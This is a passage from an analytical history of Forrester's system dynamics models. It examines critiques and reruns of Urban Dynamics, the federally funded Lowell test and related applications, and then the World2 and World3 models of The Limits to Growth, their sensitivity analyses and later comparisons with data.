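One of these was the factor for housing programmes in the migration formula. It can rise to three, so the existence of a building programme can by itself triple the number of underemployed people who come. The formula already has a separate factor for available housing, so it seems to count the same attraction twice. Jarzynka had other reasons to doubt it. Federal money goes to most cities, so a programme gives no single city much advantage. Waiting lists are long, and studies of who moves into vacated homes suggest that the cheapest ones usually go to people already living in the city. Poor people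 elsewhere may not hear about the new homes or be able to afford the move.

She set the factor to one, which removed the extra attraction. The city had somewhat fewer underemployed people and slightly lower unemployment, but the overall pattern was the same. It also held when she halved or doubled the rate of building. This is probably because jobs are easier to find when fewer people come, and the better job prospects attract some of the people the programme no longer does. A critic who examined only this factor would have found a bad assumption without weakening the conclusion.

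Another doubtful assumption was that homes only lose value as they age. Jarzynka compared the typical age and value of housing across about 280 American metropolitan areas. She found no significant relationship in the 1990 data. In the 2000 data newer housing was worth more, but the correlation was only 0.13, so age accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in value. These are crude averages, but they do not support a strong rule that housing declines with age. She then changed the model so that some old homes became premium housing, as happens when a neighbourhood gentrifies, and the results again barely changed.

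Separating out unlivable homes made much more difference. Forrester's model counts derelict buildings as low-cost housing, so the stagnant city appears to have a surplus of homes, and a programme that builds more adds to it. Jarzynka moved the derelict homes into a separate stock and let only livable ones attract people. The surplus became a shortage, which she thought closer to conditions in real cities. She also kept the extra attraction of housing programmes switched off.

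| Version of the model | Building low-cost homes | Demolishing slums |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester's original | Unemployment rises | Unemployment falls |
| Extra attraction of programmes removed | Unemployment rises slightly less | Not rerun |
| Derelict homes also separated | Unemployment still rises | Almost no effect |

In the last version, demolition removed only derelict homes. This freed some land without reducing the number of homes people could live in, and it did almost nothing for the city. It probably also cleared less land than Forrester's policy, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of land. But the result suggests that much of the benefit in the original model came from removing homes that poor people could have used. That fits Forrester's statement that revival needs a housing shortage. A mayor who thought "demolish slums" meant clearing only empty ruins would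 have misunderstood the advice.

The case against building held up better. Even when the city began with a housing shortage, new low-cost homes relieved crowding but increased unemployment and made it harder for the underemployed to move up. At a fifth of Forrester's building rate, the programme supplied roughly the homes people needed, and employment still got worse. Employment also got worse when the programme built homes for skilled workers. In the model, then, housing of any kind is the problem, so the usual summary of Forrester's advice, which mentions only low-cost housing, is too narrow.

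Rent vouchers were an exception. Jarzynka gave new vouchers each year to 2 per cent of the underemployed, who used them to rent existing homes from private landlords. This eased the shortage without increasing unemployment. This may be partly because vouchers use no extra land, though she also noted that the programme was small compared with the housing stock.

Jarzynka concluded that her changes mostly supported Forrester. That fairly describes what happened in the model, and her conclusion is somewhat more credible because she had hoped for the opposite result. But she kept two important assumptions. Poor people still moved to the city when livable homes were available, and homes still competed with businesses for a fixed supply of land. In the invented town, the harm disappeared when newcomers ignored housing. These reruns cannot measure how strongly real people respond to housing.

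Detroit is a difficult case for Forrester's assumption that making land available to industry attracts firms. The city built little public housing, cleared slums, and set aside large sites for industry near good transport. It also had a skilled workforce. But car makers moved to places with cheaper labour, their suppliers followed, and the city ended up with about 60,000 empty lots.

Jarzynka reproduced something like Detroit by changing how better-off people respond to poor neighbours, which she used as a rough substitute for the racial discrimination missing from the model. In the original model, skilled workers find a city with equal numbers of skilled workers and underemployed people 80 per cent as attractive as one with two skilled workers for every underemployed person. She reduced this to 50 per cent and applied the same relationship to managers. Every group shrank by at least a tenth,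 and much of the land emptied.

Jarzynka took this as a sign that the model was robust, since a small adjustment let it fit an awkward case. It is also a reason to be cautious about the advice, because nobody had measured the curve she changed, and that curve determined whether the city was short of land. In a city that already has thousands of empty lots, demolishing more homes would probably just create more of them. Jarzynka did not test demolition on this version, so its effect in the model is unknown.

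### What was a finding and what was a choice

The finding is that building a lot of housing can raise a city's unemployment if cheap homes attract many poor people from elsewhere and if homes take land that employers would otherwise use. Jarzynka's reruns make it unlikely that this result depended on the more obviously dubious numbers in the model. Officials could investigate whether it applies to their city by finding out, for example, where the tenants of new homes come from and whether firms want the land. Forrester had not shown in 1969 that either condition held in any real city. Alfeld, who directed MIT's urban dynamics work in the early 1970s, still saw a future for the model in *Urban dynamics*, written 25 years after Forrester's book. But he could only wonder what might have happened if planners had adopted it as a central tool.

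The advice to stop building also depends on what counts as success. Forrester judged the city largely by how much land businesses occupied and by how many skilled workers it had for each underemployed person. On those measures, a city improves when poor people leave or never arrive. He also gave great weight to results decades away, while Jarzynka preferred to begin by improving conditions for the people already there. When skilled workers leave homes empty and poorer families move in, this counts as housing decline in Forrester's model, but researchers who study these moves record that the families have found somewhere better to live.

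The measure also leaves some residents out. About a third of American public housing is for older people, who are mostly not looking for work. Forrester's model does not include age, so it counts a flat for a retired widow as one more flat that attracts job seekers. A council that wanted to house retired people could accept everything the model implies about unemployment and still build flats for them.

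Forrester's standard was the long-run welfare of the whole country. By that standard, the people who stay away because there is no home for them matter as much as the people who get jobs on the cleared land. His model cannot compare the two groups because it stops counting anyone who leaves the city.

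## The federal test of Urban Dynamics in Lowell, Massachusetts

Forrester's advice reached the White House almost as soon as he published it. Wood reports that Moynihan circulated *Urban Dynamics* among Nixon's staff. In his letter inviting Forrester to Washington, Moynihan asked "what the Federal government might do in response".

That question fits Wood's suspicion that Moynihan cared mainly about the conclusions, though any busy official might have asked it. Moynihan seems to have had little interest in Forrester's remedy. The Harvard Crimson's *The City Moynihanism* (1969) described his own programme, which favoured giving poor people cash instead of services and included a "dispersal strategy" that, according to the article, was likely to lose Nixon white voters. Moynihan probably took a general argument against the existing programmes from the book, but not its equations or its proposal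 for demolition.

In January 1973 the Nixon administration suspended new commitments to subsidised housing. This was consistent with Forrester's advice, but neither Wood's history nor Ulak's *Diagrammatic Abstractions* (2023) shows a link between the two. Nor does the memoir by Alfeld, who regretted that Washington had ignored the model and so had good reason to mention any link. One may still have existed, but the timing doesn't support it. Moynihan left the White House in December 1970, according to the catalogue of the Richard Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's *Daniel Patrick Moynihan Papers, White House Central Files, 1969-1970*. The government's own test of the model was only three months old when the freeze began.

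Ulak comes closest to suggesting a connection. By May 1973 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was negotiating an $85,000 study of national housing needs with the Joint Center for Urban Studies, run by Harvard and MIT. HUD was to consider the study for the president's report on housing policy. Ulak counts the study among the grants for applying *Urban Dynamics*, but gives no evidence that the Joint Center used Forrester's model. The Joint Center also had its own computer model, which Birch, Brown and colleagues described for HUD in *The Community Analysis Model*.

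Forrester may have had more influence on opinion. Wood names him as an influence on the sociologist Nathan Glazer, who argued in 1971 that social policy could do little about inequality in cities. Ulak goes further and says *Urban Dynamics* helped turn Americans against public housing. She cites a 1988 lecture in which Forrester said his view of low-cost housing had become much more widely accepted. His view may have spread as he said, but opinion could have changed without him.

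### A committee that wanted data

On 6 October 1972 HUD gave Forrester's group at MIT about $210,000 to make the model more useful to city administrators and to increase confidence in it. The contract ran for 18 months, though Alfeld remembered two years. The group was to extend the model, apply it to Lowell, an old manufacturing city near Boston, and find out who else was trying to use it. The model's builders were already at work in Lowell before HUD paid for the test. *Lowell dynamics* (Schroeder, 1972), a master's thesis that Forrester supervised, had applied the theory there.

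An advisory committee from universities and city governments was to guide the project and judge the results. HUD insisted that the committee include some of the model's harshest critics. The main account of what followed is by Alfeld, who directed the project. He published it in 1995, more than 20 years later, and it is also the source for the letters the two sides exchanged.

The committee wanted published data or research to support each relationship in the model. The model had little of either, so the members rejected essentially all of it. The MIT group asked them for rival hypotheses to test. HUD replied in May 1973 that if the committee found a hypothesis weak and did not correct it, "this isn't evidence that the hypothesis should stand". In June Forrester answered that HUD was applying the standards of other kinds of modelling, and that "the strength of system dynamics arises from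 these differences".

HUD's logic was right, since people can have good reason to doubt an explanation without having a better one. But a mayor has to make a housing decision this year, and a mayor who rejects the model must rely on guesses that nobody has tested either. For that decision, it is fair to ask critics what they would use instead. Measuring the few relationships that the advice depended on would have been more useful. For example, a survey of where the tenants of Lowell's newest homes had come from would have tested the assumption about migration, probably for a small part of the grant. Alfeld doesn't report that either side suggested such a survey.

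The MIT group responded to criticism. Alfeld's bibliography lists several papers dated 6 April 1973 on topics including the city's boundary, housing and migration, and how much the results changed when the model's numbers changed. The group also wrote about the missing suburbs, which HUD officials had complained about. Such papers could clarify how the model behaved but could not replace measurements of real cities.

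The committee members also had no practical way to run the model, which needed a mainframe computer. To test a hypothesis, they would have had to ask the MIT group to run the model and explain the result, and they were unwilling to rely on the group. This limited the value of the invitation to propose rival hypotheses, because the people under review would have done all the testing.

### What a matching curve can prove

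The group adapted the model to Lowell by changing a few of its numbers until it reproduced the city's historical growth. The only hard evidence was a few newspaper stories and census data on population. The group had no comparable records of housing and employment, although the advice was about how housing affects employment.

In the invented town, after the council built 1,600 homes, the town settled at 10,800 workers, 800 empty homes and 16.7 per cent unemployment. If newcomers instead cared only about unemployment, and firms created 800 jobs for reasons unrelated to the homes, people would arrive until the number of unemployed returned to 1,000. The town would again have 10,800 workers and 800 empty homes, but unemployment would be 9.3 per cent and the new homes would have done no harm. Even with perfect records of population and housing, a historian would need employment records to tell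 the two cases apart. Lowell lacked those records.

### What Lowell did

Lowell had a persistent unemployment rate of about 12 per cent, and old mills and ageing factories covered nearly all its land. The MIT group urged the city to save every possible site for employers. Alfeld's best example is a factory that a defence firm had built beside a new highway, the first new industrial building in Lowell for more than two decades. The government cancelled the firm's contract a year later, and the building stood empty for another year. The firm then lent it rent-free to the school board, and teenagers attended "Factory High" there for a year. The firm then offered to sell the board the building cheaply.

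Lowell badly needed a new high school, but the board refused. It argued publicly that no new industry could ever use the building if the school stayed. According to Alfeld, the computer company Wang bought the building six months later and brought 1,000 jobs to the city.

The city council also offered existing firms incentives to refurbish their buildings and expand. It enforced the building code strictly, which made some owners renovate and, in Alfeld's view, slowed the decay of older neighbourhoods. In the theory, better-kept homes take longer to become cheap housing. But Alfeld does not report that Lowell demolished slums or stopped building low-cost homes. By his account, the city followed the less controversial half of the advice, so even a clear success would have been little evidence about the other half.

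#### Objections to clearance

Ulak reports that the city had already displaced people from one neighbourhood for a highway, and that in 1972 strong protests led the council to reject a plan to tear down slum housing next to it for a road and commercial buildings. The MIT group received its grant a few months later, and some residents suspected the project was a pretext for reviving the plan. Some HUD officials were uneasy too, because most residents of the low-income housing to be demolished under the theory were people of colour.

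Alfeld mentions none of this. He writes that Lowell's political leaders embraced the model and that residents took seriously the advice to save land for jobs. Both accounts could be accurate, since people may want a factory on an empty industrial site and still object to losing their homes.

Forrester had met similar objections in person. In a 1989 talk, quoted in *How the Urban Decay Crisis Was Solved*, he described presenting the book to a group of city officials soon after it came out. A black official from Harlem called it "just another way to trample on the rights of the poor people" and said that Harlem did not have too much housing. In a second session he began asking questions. He later brought Forrester a report on the number of empty homes in each New York borough and how fast people were abandoning housing, and he became an enthusiastic supporter.

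Forrester concluded that people needed three to five hours to understand the argument, and that they grew angrier during that time and would walk out if they could. An official's change of mind after looking at his own city's records deserves some weight. But empty buildings indicate surplus housing only if people could live in them, and when Jarzynka separated derelict homes from livable ones, most of the benefit of demolition disappeared. Forrester is also the only source for the story, and an argument can persuade people who stay for five hours and still be wrong.

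### Why nobody could say whether it had worked

Alfeld concedes that too many outside factors affected Lowell's decisions for anyone to isolate the model's influence. He nevertheless maintains that the model helped, writing, "We who worked there know that it did."

It is unclear whether the model changed what the city did. The Lowell City Development Authority (1970) had already called for adequate land for each activity, in a plan that HUD partly funded. With 12 per cent unemployment, the city might have held out for an employer without a simulation. But turning down a cheap school building is hard for a school board, and Alfeld may be right that the theory helped people agree to do it.

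No one could tell whether the city's choices reduced unemployment either. Wang might have added the jobs anyway, since the factory was beside a highway and the company had its own reasons for expanding. Another town may also have lost the jobs that Lowell gained, in which case the city's policies did not benefit the country as a whole, which was Forrester's standard. A comparison with similar mill cities that had ignored the theory would have helped, but Alfeld describes none. He also mentions no forecast for Lowell that someone could have checked later.

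Forrester usually ran each policy in his simulated city for 50 years, but the contract lasted 18 months and the group had no money to follow Lowell for long afterwards. About 50 years have since passed. The City of Lowell's *Lowell Forward Final Report* (2024) describes underused land where homes could be built and households struggling with housing costs, almost the reverse of the stagnant city in the model, which had spare housing and no land. This does not show whether the advice of the 1970s was right, because too much else has happened to Lowell since.

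HUD concluded that the group had nothing to offer and never extended the contract. Forrester had seen that social policies need proper trials. In private notes from 1970, which Ulak quotes, he complained that "Social experiment is handicapped by a tradition requiring equality to all persons". He wanted to exempt some cities from certain laws until researchers had evaluated the results. Such a trial might have answered HUD's questions, but it would have put the city's residents at risk, and the protests in Lowell suggest that they would have objected.

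### Boston and Concord

In the autumn of 1973 the Kennedy Foundation gave the group $50,000 for its next project, a review of Boston's new ten-year plan. Before each in a series of lunches for officials, business leaders and academics, the city's planning agency circulated a paper on part of the plan, and the MIT group attached a critique. The group saw little prospect of large-scale clearance because Boston's older neighbourhoods were firmly established. It recommended more jobs and education for poorer residents and repairs to existing housing, advice that few mayors would have found surprising.

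The group warned that the planned office towers would bring well-paid jobs for suburban commuters while poorer residents stayed trapped in ageing housing. Alfeld wrote in 1995 that exactly this had happened. He also wrote that Boston had become much like every other American city, which weakens his case, since cities with different plans had apparently ended up the same way. He blamed his own group for the project's failure, saying it had asked for everything to change at once and ignored what politicians needed in the short term.

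Concord, a prosperous town near Boston where both Forrester and Alfeld lived, was much more receptive. Several prominent residents approached Forrester in late 1972 because they feared growth would ruin the town's character. Alfeld met a group of them every two weeks and began with models that had only two stocks. These models used Forrester's premise that migration evens out the attractiveness of places. If that premise held, Concord could not avoid every drawback, but it could choose which ones would keep people away. The residents were willing to accept narrow roads and few town services. They wanted to keep good schools, woodland and reasonable taxes, and to have homes their children could afford.

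In the larger models that followed, they could not have all of this. Limiting housing was what stopped growth, and it made homes expensive. The town bought building plots along scenic roads and restricted the expansion of its utilities. Alfeld gives these figures for what happened next:

| | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 15,000 | 16,500 |
| Homes | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Price of a three-bedroom house | $42,500 | over $300,000 |

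Young families could rarely afford to move in, and the town's population aged. Alfeld remarks that the burden fell only on newcomers, who had no seat on the committee.

Unlike HUD's advisers, the residents could follow the models closely enough to see what led to the conclusions. Forrester's corporate clients had also lacked this understanding. He said in strategy+business's *The Prophet of Unintended Consequences* that they saw the logic of his results but "had not internalized the process of getting there". In Concord, understanding the models made people face a choice they would have preferred to avoid.

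The exercise did not show that the models were accurate. A town that restricts building will grow slowly regardless of what attracts people to it, because newcomers have nowhere to live. The rise in house prices is also hard to interpret, because American consumer prices more than tripled over those 20 years and Alfeld gives no figures for neighbouring towns. The exercise left out unemployment, so it did not test the claim that had divided the experts over Lowell. The residents also already wanted a way to stop growth, which made it easier for them to accept a theory that provided one.

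Alfeld concluded that modellers should offer answers, not models. As planning director of Marlborough, another Massachusetts city, he wrote a plan in the mid-1970s that followed nearly all of Forrester's ideas for reviving a city without mentioning *Urban Dynamics* or simulation. Every citizens' group endorsed it. People could judge most of its measures, such as repaving streets, repairing houses and buying woodland, on their merits, but they could not question the theory behind the plan because they did not know about it.

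His later client, the developer of Palm Coast in Florida, wanted a model to help persuade state officials that it should not have to build the required share of affordable homes every year, because older houses would become cheap in time. The modelling lasted nearly a decade. It was busiest before official hearings and slowed each time the developer got its permits.

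## World3 and The Limits to Growth

While critics were still arguing about his city model, Forrester built a model of the whole world. In June 1970 he spoke in Bern to the Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, industrialists and civil servants. Aurelio Peccei, the Italian industrialist who was the Club's driving force, thought that poverty, pollution and population growth were parts of one problem and that the world was managing it badly. Forrester sketched a world model on the flight home and published a developed version, World2, in his 1971 book *World Dynamics*. According to *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976), the Club set up a one-year research programme at MIT with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation. Forrester's former student Dennis Meadows led the programme, and his team enlarged World2 into World3.

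### Forrester's runs and his remedy

World2 has five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital that goes to farming. Capital raises living standards, but it produces pollution and uses up resources that are never replenished. Heavy pollution kills people and damages harvests. In the basic run, a score that Forrester called quality of life peaks in the 1950s, and by 2020 it has fallen far enough to stop population growth. Capital and population then decline gradually as resources run down.

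Forrester next supposed that better technology cut resource use by 75 per cent in 1970 without lowering the material standard of living. The outcome was much worse than in the basic run, where scarce materials had held industry back and so limited pollution. Now industry kept growing until it caused a pollution crisis. Population peaked in 2030 and fell to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. But Forrester changed only the use of resources in this run, so the same amount of industry polluted as much as before with a quarter of the materials. That seems unlikely, since mining and waste cause a good deal of pollution.

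Other apparent improvements backfired. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems (Part II)*, Forrester simulated a 20 per cent increase in investment, and the pollution crisis arrived before resources ran low. When he also halved the birth rate, population fell at first, but better living standards pushed it up again. The crisis came at about the same time because pollution depended more on industry than on the number of people. In another run, he raised investment, lowered resource use and halved the pollution that industry produced. This postponed the crisis by 20 years, and by then the population was 25 per cent larger.

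His remedy changed five settings at once in 1970:

| Setting | Change |
|---|---|
| Investment | −40% |
| Birth rate | −50% |
| Pollution from industry | −50% |
| Resource use | −75% |
| Food production | −20% |

These are changes to the model's "normal" rates, which other conditions then raise or lower, so a 20 per cent cut in the normal rate for food need not mean 20 per cent less food. With all five changes, population levelled off, pollution stayed near its 1970 level and quality of life rose by about half.

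Forrester called the cuts in investment and food counterintuitive and expected people to resist them. Lower investment keeps industry small. Lower food production slows population growth, and in this model a larger population eventually makes life worse for everyone. But his paper has no run with only the other three changes, so readers could not tell whether these two painful cuts were necessary. The score is also a world average, which takes no account of who would eat less. Forrester suggested that poor countries might be unwise to industrialise on the Western pattern, and a government in one of those countries could reasonably have wanted to see a run without the two cuts.

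### One limit after another

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows et al., 1972) presented World3, which covers population, farming, industry, resources and pollution in more detail than World2, to general readers. The science writer Brian Hayes translated the program line by line for "Computation and the Human Predicament" (*American Scientist*, 2012) and found about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Only 33 of the equations calculate stocks and flows. Most of the complexity was in the others, where he kept finding choices that a reader of the book would not notice. For example, the program calculates life expectancy by multiplying together the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding, and keeps the answer between 20 and 80 years. Adding the effects instead might have produced very different results.

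The standard run assumes that people and economies go on behaving as they had since 1900, and that in 1970 the world had enough resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Growth uses up those resources much sooner. As the best ores run out, extraction takes more capital and leaves less to invest. Eventually too little is invested to replace the machines that wear out. Industrial output then falls, along with the farming and health care that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while and then drops as food and medical services run short.

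Meadows and colleagues then eased the limits one by one, with the new technologies starting in 1975. Growth ended before 2100 every time.

| What they changed | What ended growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard run) | Shortage of resources |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| The same, with recycling that cuts the need for new materials to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food |
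| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control instead of higher yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later |
| All of these together | Food, resources and pollution at once |

Much of this pattern comes from the arithmetic of steady growth. Suppose the world has enough of some material to last 250 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 4 per cent a year.

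| Supply at today's rate of use | How long it lasts with 4% growth |
|---|---|
| 250 years | 61 years |
| 500 years | 78 years |
| 1,000 years | 95 years |

Doubling the supply adds only 17 years, and doubling it again adds another 17. Cutting use once by 75 per cent has the same effect as quadrupling the supply. Similarly, if filters remove three-quarters of the pollution from every factory, but the number of factories grows by 4 per cent a year, total pollution returns to its old level after 35 years. In the run with doubled farm yields, industrial output quadrupled and cancelled out the effect of the pollution controls.

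In World3, growth overshoots its limits because feedback arrives late. By the time the damage is obvious, more of it is already on the way. Some pollutants take 20 years to make people ill, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after couples start having only two children, because so many people are still young. Without such delays, growth might slow gently as it neared a limit instead of ending in collapse.

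Slowing growth itself did prevent collapse. As Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) explain in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*, this took drastic changes, such as limiting families to two children and investing only enough to replace worn-out capital.

### The missing technical progress

Economists mostly attacked how technology works in these runs, where it improves once, by a fixed factor, and then stops while industry keeps growing. If pollution per unit of output instead fell by 4 per cent every year, industry could grow by 4 per cent a year without adding to pollution. Meadows and colleagues treated each technology separately instead of including general progress, because contraceptives, new grains and oil rigs affect different parts of the world economy. That is a good reason to use several rates of progress, but not to set them all to zero. They also wrote that they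 had made the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, which may have been true for the amount of resources but not for the pace of invention.

Robert Boyd tested the point in 1972 by adding technology to World2 as another stock, with the effects a technological optimist would expect. In the modified model, growth continued without a collapse. A group at the University of Sussex published a book-length critique in 1973, arguing that enough technical and social progress could overcome natural limits or keep postponing them. MacNeil's *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (2025) criticises the Sussex researchers for demanding precise data from the MIT team while taking progress on faith. That criticism seems partly fair, because assuming that progress will continue is also a guess about the future, although a long historical record supports it.

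The economist William Nordhaus had criticised World2 in 1973 in an article subtitled "Measurement without Data". In *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992) he used a much smaller model to work out how much progress would be enough. Output in it depends on labour, capital, land and resources. A 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 per cent. The corresponding figures are 0.2 per cent for capital and 0.1 per cent each for land and resources. Population grows by 1 per cent a year, the amount of land is fixed, the flow of resources shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, and capital grows in step with output. If technology improves at a yearly rate h, output per person grows each year by:

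(h − 0.2 × 1% − 0.1 × 0.5%) ÷ 0.8

The first subtraction accounts for spreading the same land and resources over more people, and the second for the shrinking flow of resources. Together they come to 0.25 per cent a year. Without technological progress, output per person falls by about 0.3 per cent a year and is roughly a quarter lower after a century. In developed countries, technology has historically improved by 1 to 2 per cent a year. Even at 1 per cent, output per person grows to about two and a half times its starting level in a century.

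This shows how much depends on an assumption the MIT team had set to zero, but it does not show that growth is safe. Nordhaus's formula leaves out pollution and delays, so it could not have produced an overshoot. It also assumes that other inputs can always replace scarce resources. If every unit of output needs some minimum amount of a resource, growth must eventually stop unless technology reduces that minimum. Prices won't solve the problem, because they "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it". Similarly, if a pollutant becomes catastrophic above a certain level and every unit of output adds to it, only technology that reduces that pollutant will help. Nordhaus concluded that the question was empirical and that theory could not settle it.

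In 1974, Forrester, Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied to Nordhaus's earlier article. One of their objections was that he had compared a single World2 curve, relating births to living standards, with figures from real countries, where food, crowding and other influences vary at the same time. They were right that this is not a fair test of one curve, but the objection has no bearing on whether technology keeps improving, which matters more to the result. Lane (2019), in *New truths begin as heresies*, thinks Nordhaus still had trouble with stocks and flows in 1992.

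### Changing the numbers

In 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh changed three of World3's parameters by 10 per cent each, starting in the simulated year 1975, and the collapse in population disappeared. The three parameters were the capital that industry needs per unit of output, the lifetime of that capital, and the share of output that people consume. Heath and colleagues cite this test as a clear example of careful sensitivity analysis.

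A rough calculation shows why such small changes matter. Suppose industry needs $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, capital lasts 15 years, people consume 40 per cent of output and firms invest 30 per cent. Industrial capital then grows by 0.30 ÷ 3 − 1 ÷ 15, or 3.3 per cent a year. Now suppose industry needs a tenth more capital, the capital wears out a tenth sooner, and people consume a tenth more, which cuts investment to 26 per cent of output. Growth drops to 0.26 ÷ 3.3 − 1 ÷ 13.5, or about 0.5 per cent a year. After 50 years, industrial capital is about 1.3 times its original size instead of five times.

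Vermeulen and de Jongh probably avoided the collapse by moving the numbers in this direction, which would have nearly stopped industrial growth. Meadows and colleagues could answer that they had recommended slower growth. The test still weakens their expectation that growth would end in collapse unless society deliberately chose otherwise. The standard run requires these three numbers to stay within 10 per cent of their old values for another century. The record up to 1970 constrains them somewhat, because the wrong combination would not reproduce past growth, but it cannot guarantee that they will stay in that range.

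Heath and colleagues ran World3 a million times, each time drawing new values for all its inputs at random from ranges around the original ones. They calculated the ranges from the original data where the data were good enough, and assigned the rest in a way they call "essentially arbitrary".

The standard deviation of population reached about 1.5 billion, which the paper gives as 0.43 of the 1970 population. That is roughly a fifth of the standard run's peak of about 7 billion. For pollution, the standard deviation was 3.6 times the 1970 level. Yet Heath and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the runs followed nearly the same shape, a rise and then a fall. Of 100 population runs they plotted, two rose slowly until 2100 without falling and one stayed low throughout.

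The stable shape is a real finding about World3, and it shows that small errors don't necessarily change the overall outcome. But the shape was stable partly because of what the test didn't vary. When the program altered a table function, it moved the whole curve up or down without changing where it bent. The program also left the equations unchanged. World3 has no renewable resources, which Heath and colleagues acknowledge nearly guarantees a collapse. Boyd had changed the outcome by adding something to the equations, and a million runs without his addition cannot rule out his result.

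### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported a close match with the standard run. His later comparisons, the last in 2014, reached the same conclusion. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis that Turner supervised, extended the work to 2019. Branderhorst, who now publishes as Gaya Herrington, compared ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution, with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3.

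The first three columns of the table summarise her scenarios. The last column gives an early sign to expect if each scenario's mechanism were at work.

| Scenario | Assumption | Outcome | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical averages continue | Collapse from lack of resources | Extraction takes a growing share of investment |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | Pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives |
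| Comprehensive technology | Unprecedented innovation | Moderate decline | The cost of clean technology squeezes farming, health and education |
| Stabilised world | Priorities shift from consumption to health and education | Welfare stays high | Industry levels off while services keep growing |

All four scenarios fitted the data closely, the second and third best and the stabilised world worst. Branderhorst called the overall fit a testament to the model's accuracy, but noted that the scenarios diverge on several variables only after 2020, and that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking. The close fit of all four is hard to use as evidence of collapse, because one scenario contains no collapse and another only a moderate decline.

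The supply table shows why we can learn so little from the match. A world with 250 years of supplies and a world with 500 would have identical records of consumption for 61 years. Someone with perfect figures for the first 60 years could not tell whether the shortage was one year away or 18. Heath and colleagues point out that an exponential curve, which never turns down, would also fit population and industrial output well so far.

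A good fit can also hide errors. When Heath and colleagues compared the standard run with data up to 2017, the population was only about 11 per cent higher than in the model. But birth and death rates had both been lower than the model's, and the two errors partly cancelled out. The fraction of resources remaining was well above that in the standard run, even on a low estimate of total fuel reserves. Since a shortage of resources causes the collapse in that run, this mismatch is more serious than the one in population. Heath and colleagues take it to mean that the decline is still to come if World3 is right. It could equally mean that the resource part of the model is wrong.

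In 2023 Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to fit recent data better. Most variables then peaked somewhat higher and a few years later, but the simulated collapse remained. This result is useful for anyone who already accepts the model's equations, but it doesn't independently support them, because the parameters were fitted to data from years of growth and the later decline still follows from the original equations.

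In the basic World3 scenario of the 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, food per person peaked in 1994 and fell by 40 per cent over the next three decades. The world's actual food supply per person has risen. Defenders can discount this error because Meadows and colleagues wrote in 1972 that the exact timing was not meaningful, but then they shouldn't treat a correct date as evidence for the model.

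The early signs in the table are better evidence because they concern the causes of each collapse. Nordhaus's figures for the United States illustrate this kind of evidence. Between 1973 and 1989, output per hour grew by 4.3 per cent a year in iron mining, 6.0 per cent in copper and 3.4 per cent in coal, compared with 0.7 per cent in business generally. In oil and gas it fell by 3.5 per cent a year. Only the oil and gas figures fit the standard run. These figures are old, come from one country and measure labour, whereas the model is about capital. Worldwide figures on the share of investment going into mines and wells would be a more direct test, and researchers could collect them without waiting for a collapse.

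Data from after 2020 should eventually distinguish between the scenarios. But the pandemic raised death rates and cut output in the first few years, and World3 leaves out epidemics. A careless comparison could mistake the drop in output for the start of the decline.

### How a scenario became a forecast

An unusually well-organised campaign promoted the book. Hecox describes how its publisher, Potomac Associates, hired a public relations firm and the Xerox Corporation paid for a launch with 250 guests at the Smithsonian Institution on 2 March 1972. Club members had been discussing the results for months before the launch, and by the summer of 1971 they and the MIT team were warning politicians, including heads of state. The Club had reason to welcome the findings because they confirmed what Peccei had believed before anyone built a model. The book sold more than 10 million copies in 30 languages.

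Sicco Mansholt, a Dutch member of the European Commission, drew on the MIT work in a February 1972 letter that proposed planning for lower material consumption, and he became the Commission's president the following month. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced part of the reasoning behind China's one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across ideas linked to the Club of Rome on a visit to Europe in 1978. Other scholars think China's leaders would have adopted the policy without him. President Reagan later rejected the idea of limits to growth.

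Reviewers were often hostile. Lane recounts that the New York Times called the book "empty and misleading". *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a paper for RAND, was more measured but concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated how suitable the model was as a policy tool.

The newspapers mostly reported that a computer had predicted collapse. Lane blames the readers, arguing that people take such results as forecasts "no matter how clear the statements to the contrary", but the statements were not all that clear. Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and that whatever validity the model had ended at the point where collapse begins. Sixteen pages earlier they had written that, without a major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century". They also called a sudden and uncontrollable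 decline the most probable result of present trends. It was correct to read this as a forecast that assumed no major change, and readers who misread it usually left out that condition.

The condition also makes the claim hard to test. Present trends never continue unchanged for a century, and birth rates have already fallen further than in the standard run. Defenders can say that people changed course in time if no collapse comes, and may claim credit for predicting a collapse even if it has some other cause, such as a war. A government could have checked the advice only if it had included dated predictions about causes, such as how much capital mining would need by 1990.

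Even the target for a stable world was hard to interpret without further explanation. *Beyond the Limits* proposed industrial output of $350 per person and said this could provide the material comforts of Europe in 1990. Nordhaus took the figure as income and compared it with the rich countries' average of $20,170. Dennis Meadows told him that it referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted that to about $1,900 of income in 1990, still less than a tenth of the rich countries' average.

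Supporters have also blurred the distinction between a scenario and a forecast. In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021), an article summarising her thesis, Herrington wrote that she knew of no other model that had forecast so accurately several decades ahead. The headline also used "forecast", a word the original authors had asked people to avoid.

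## The dispute over what makes such a model valid

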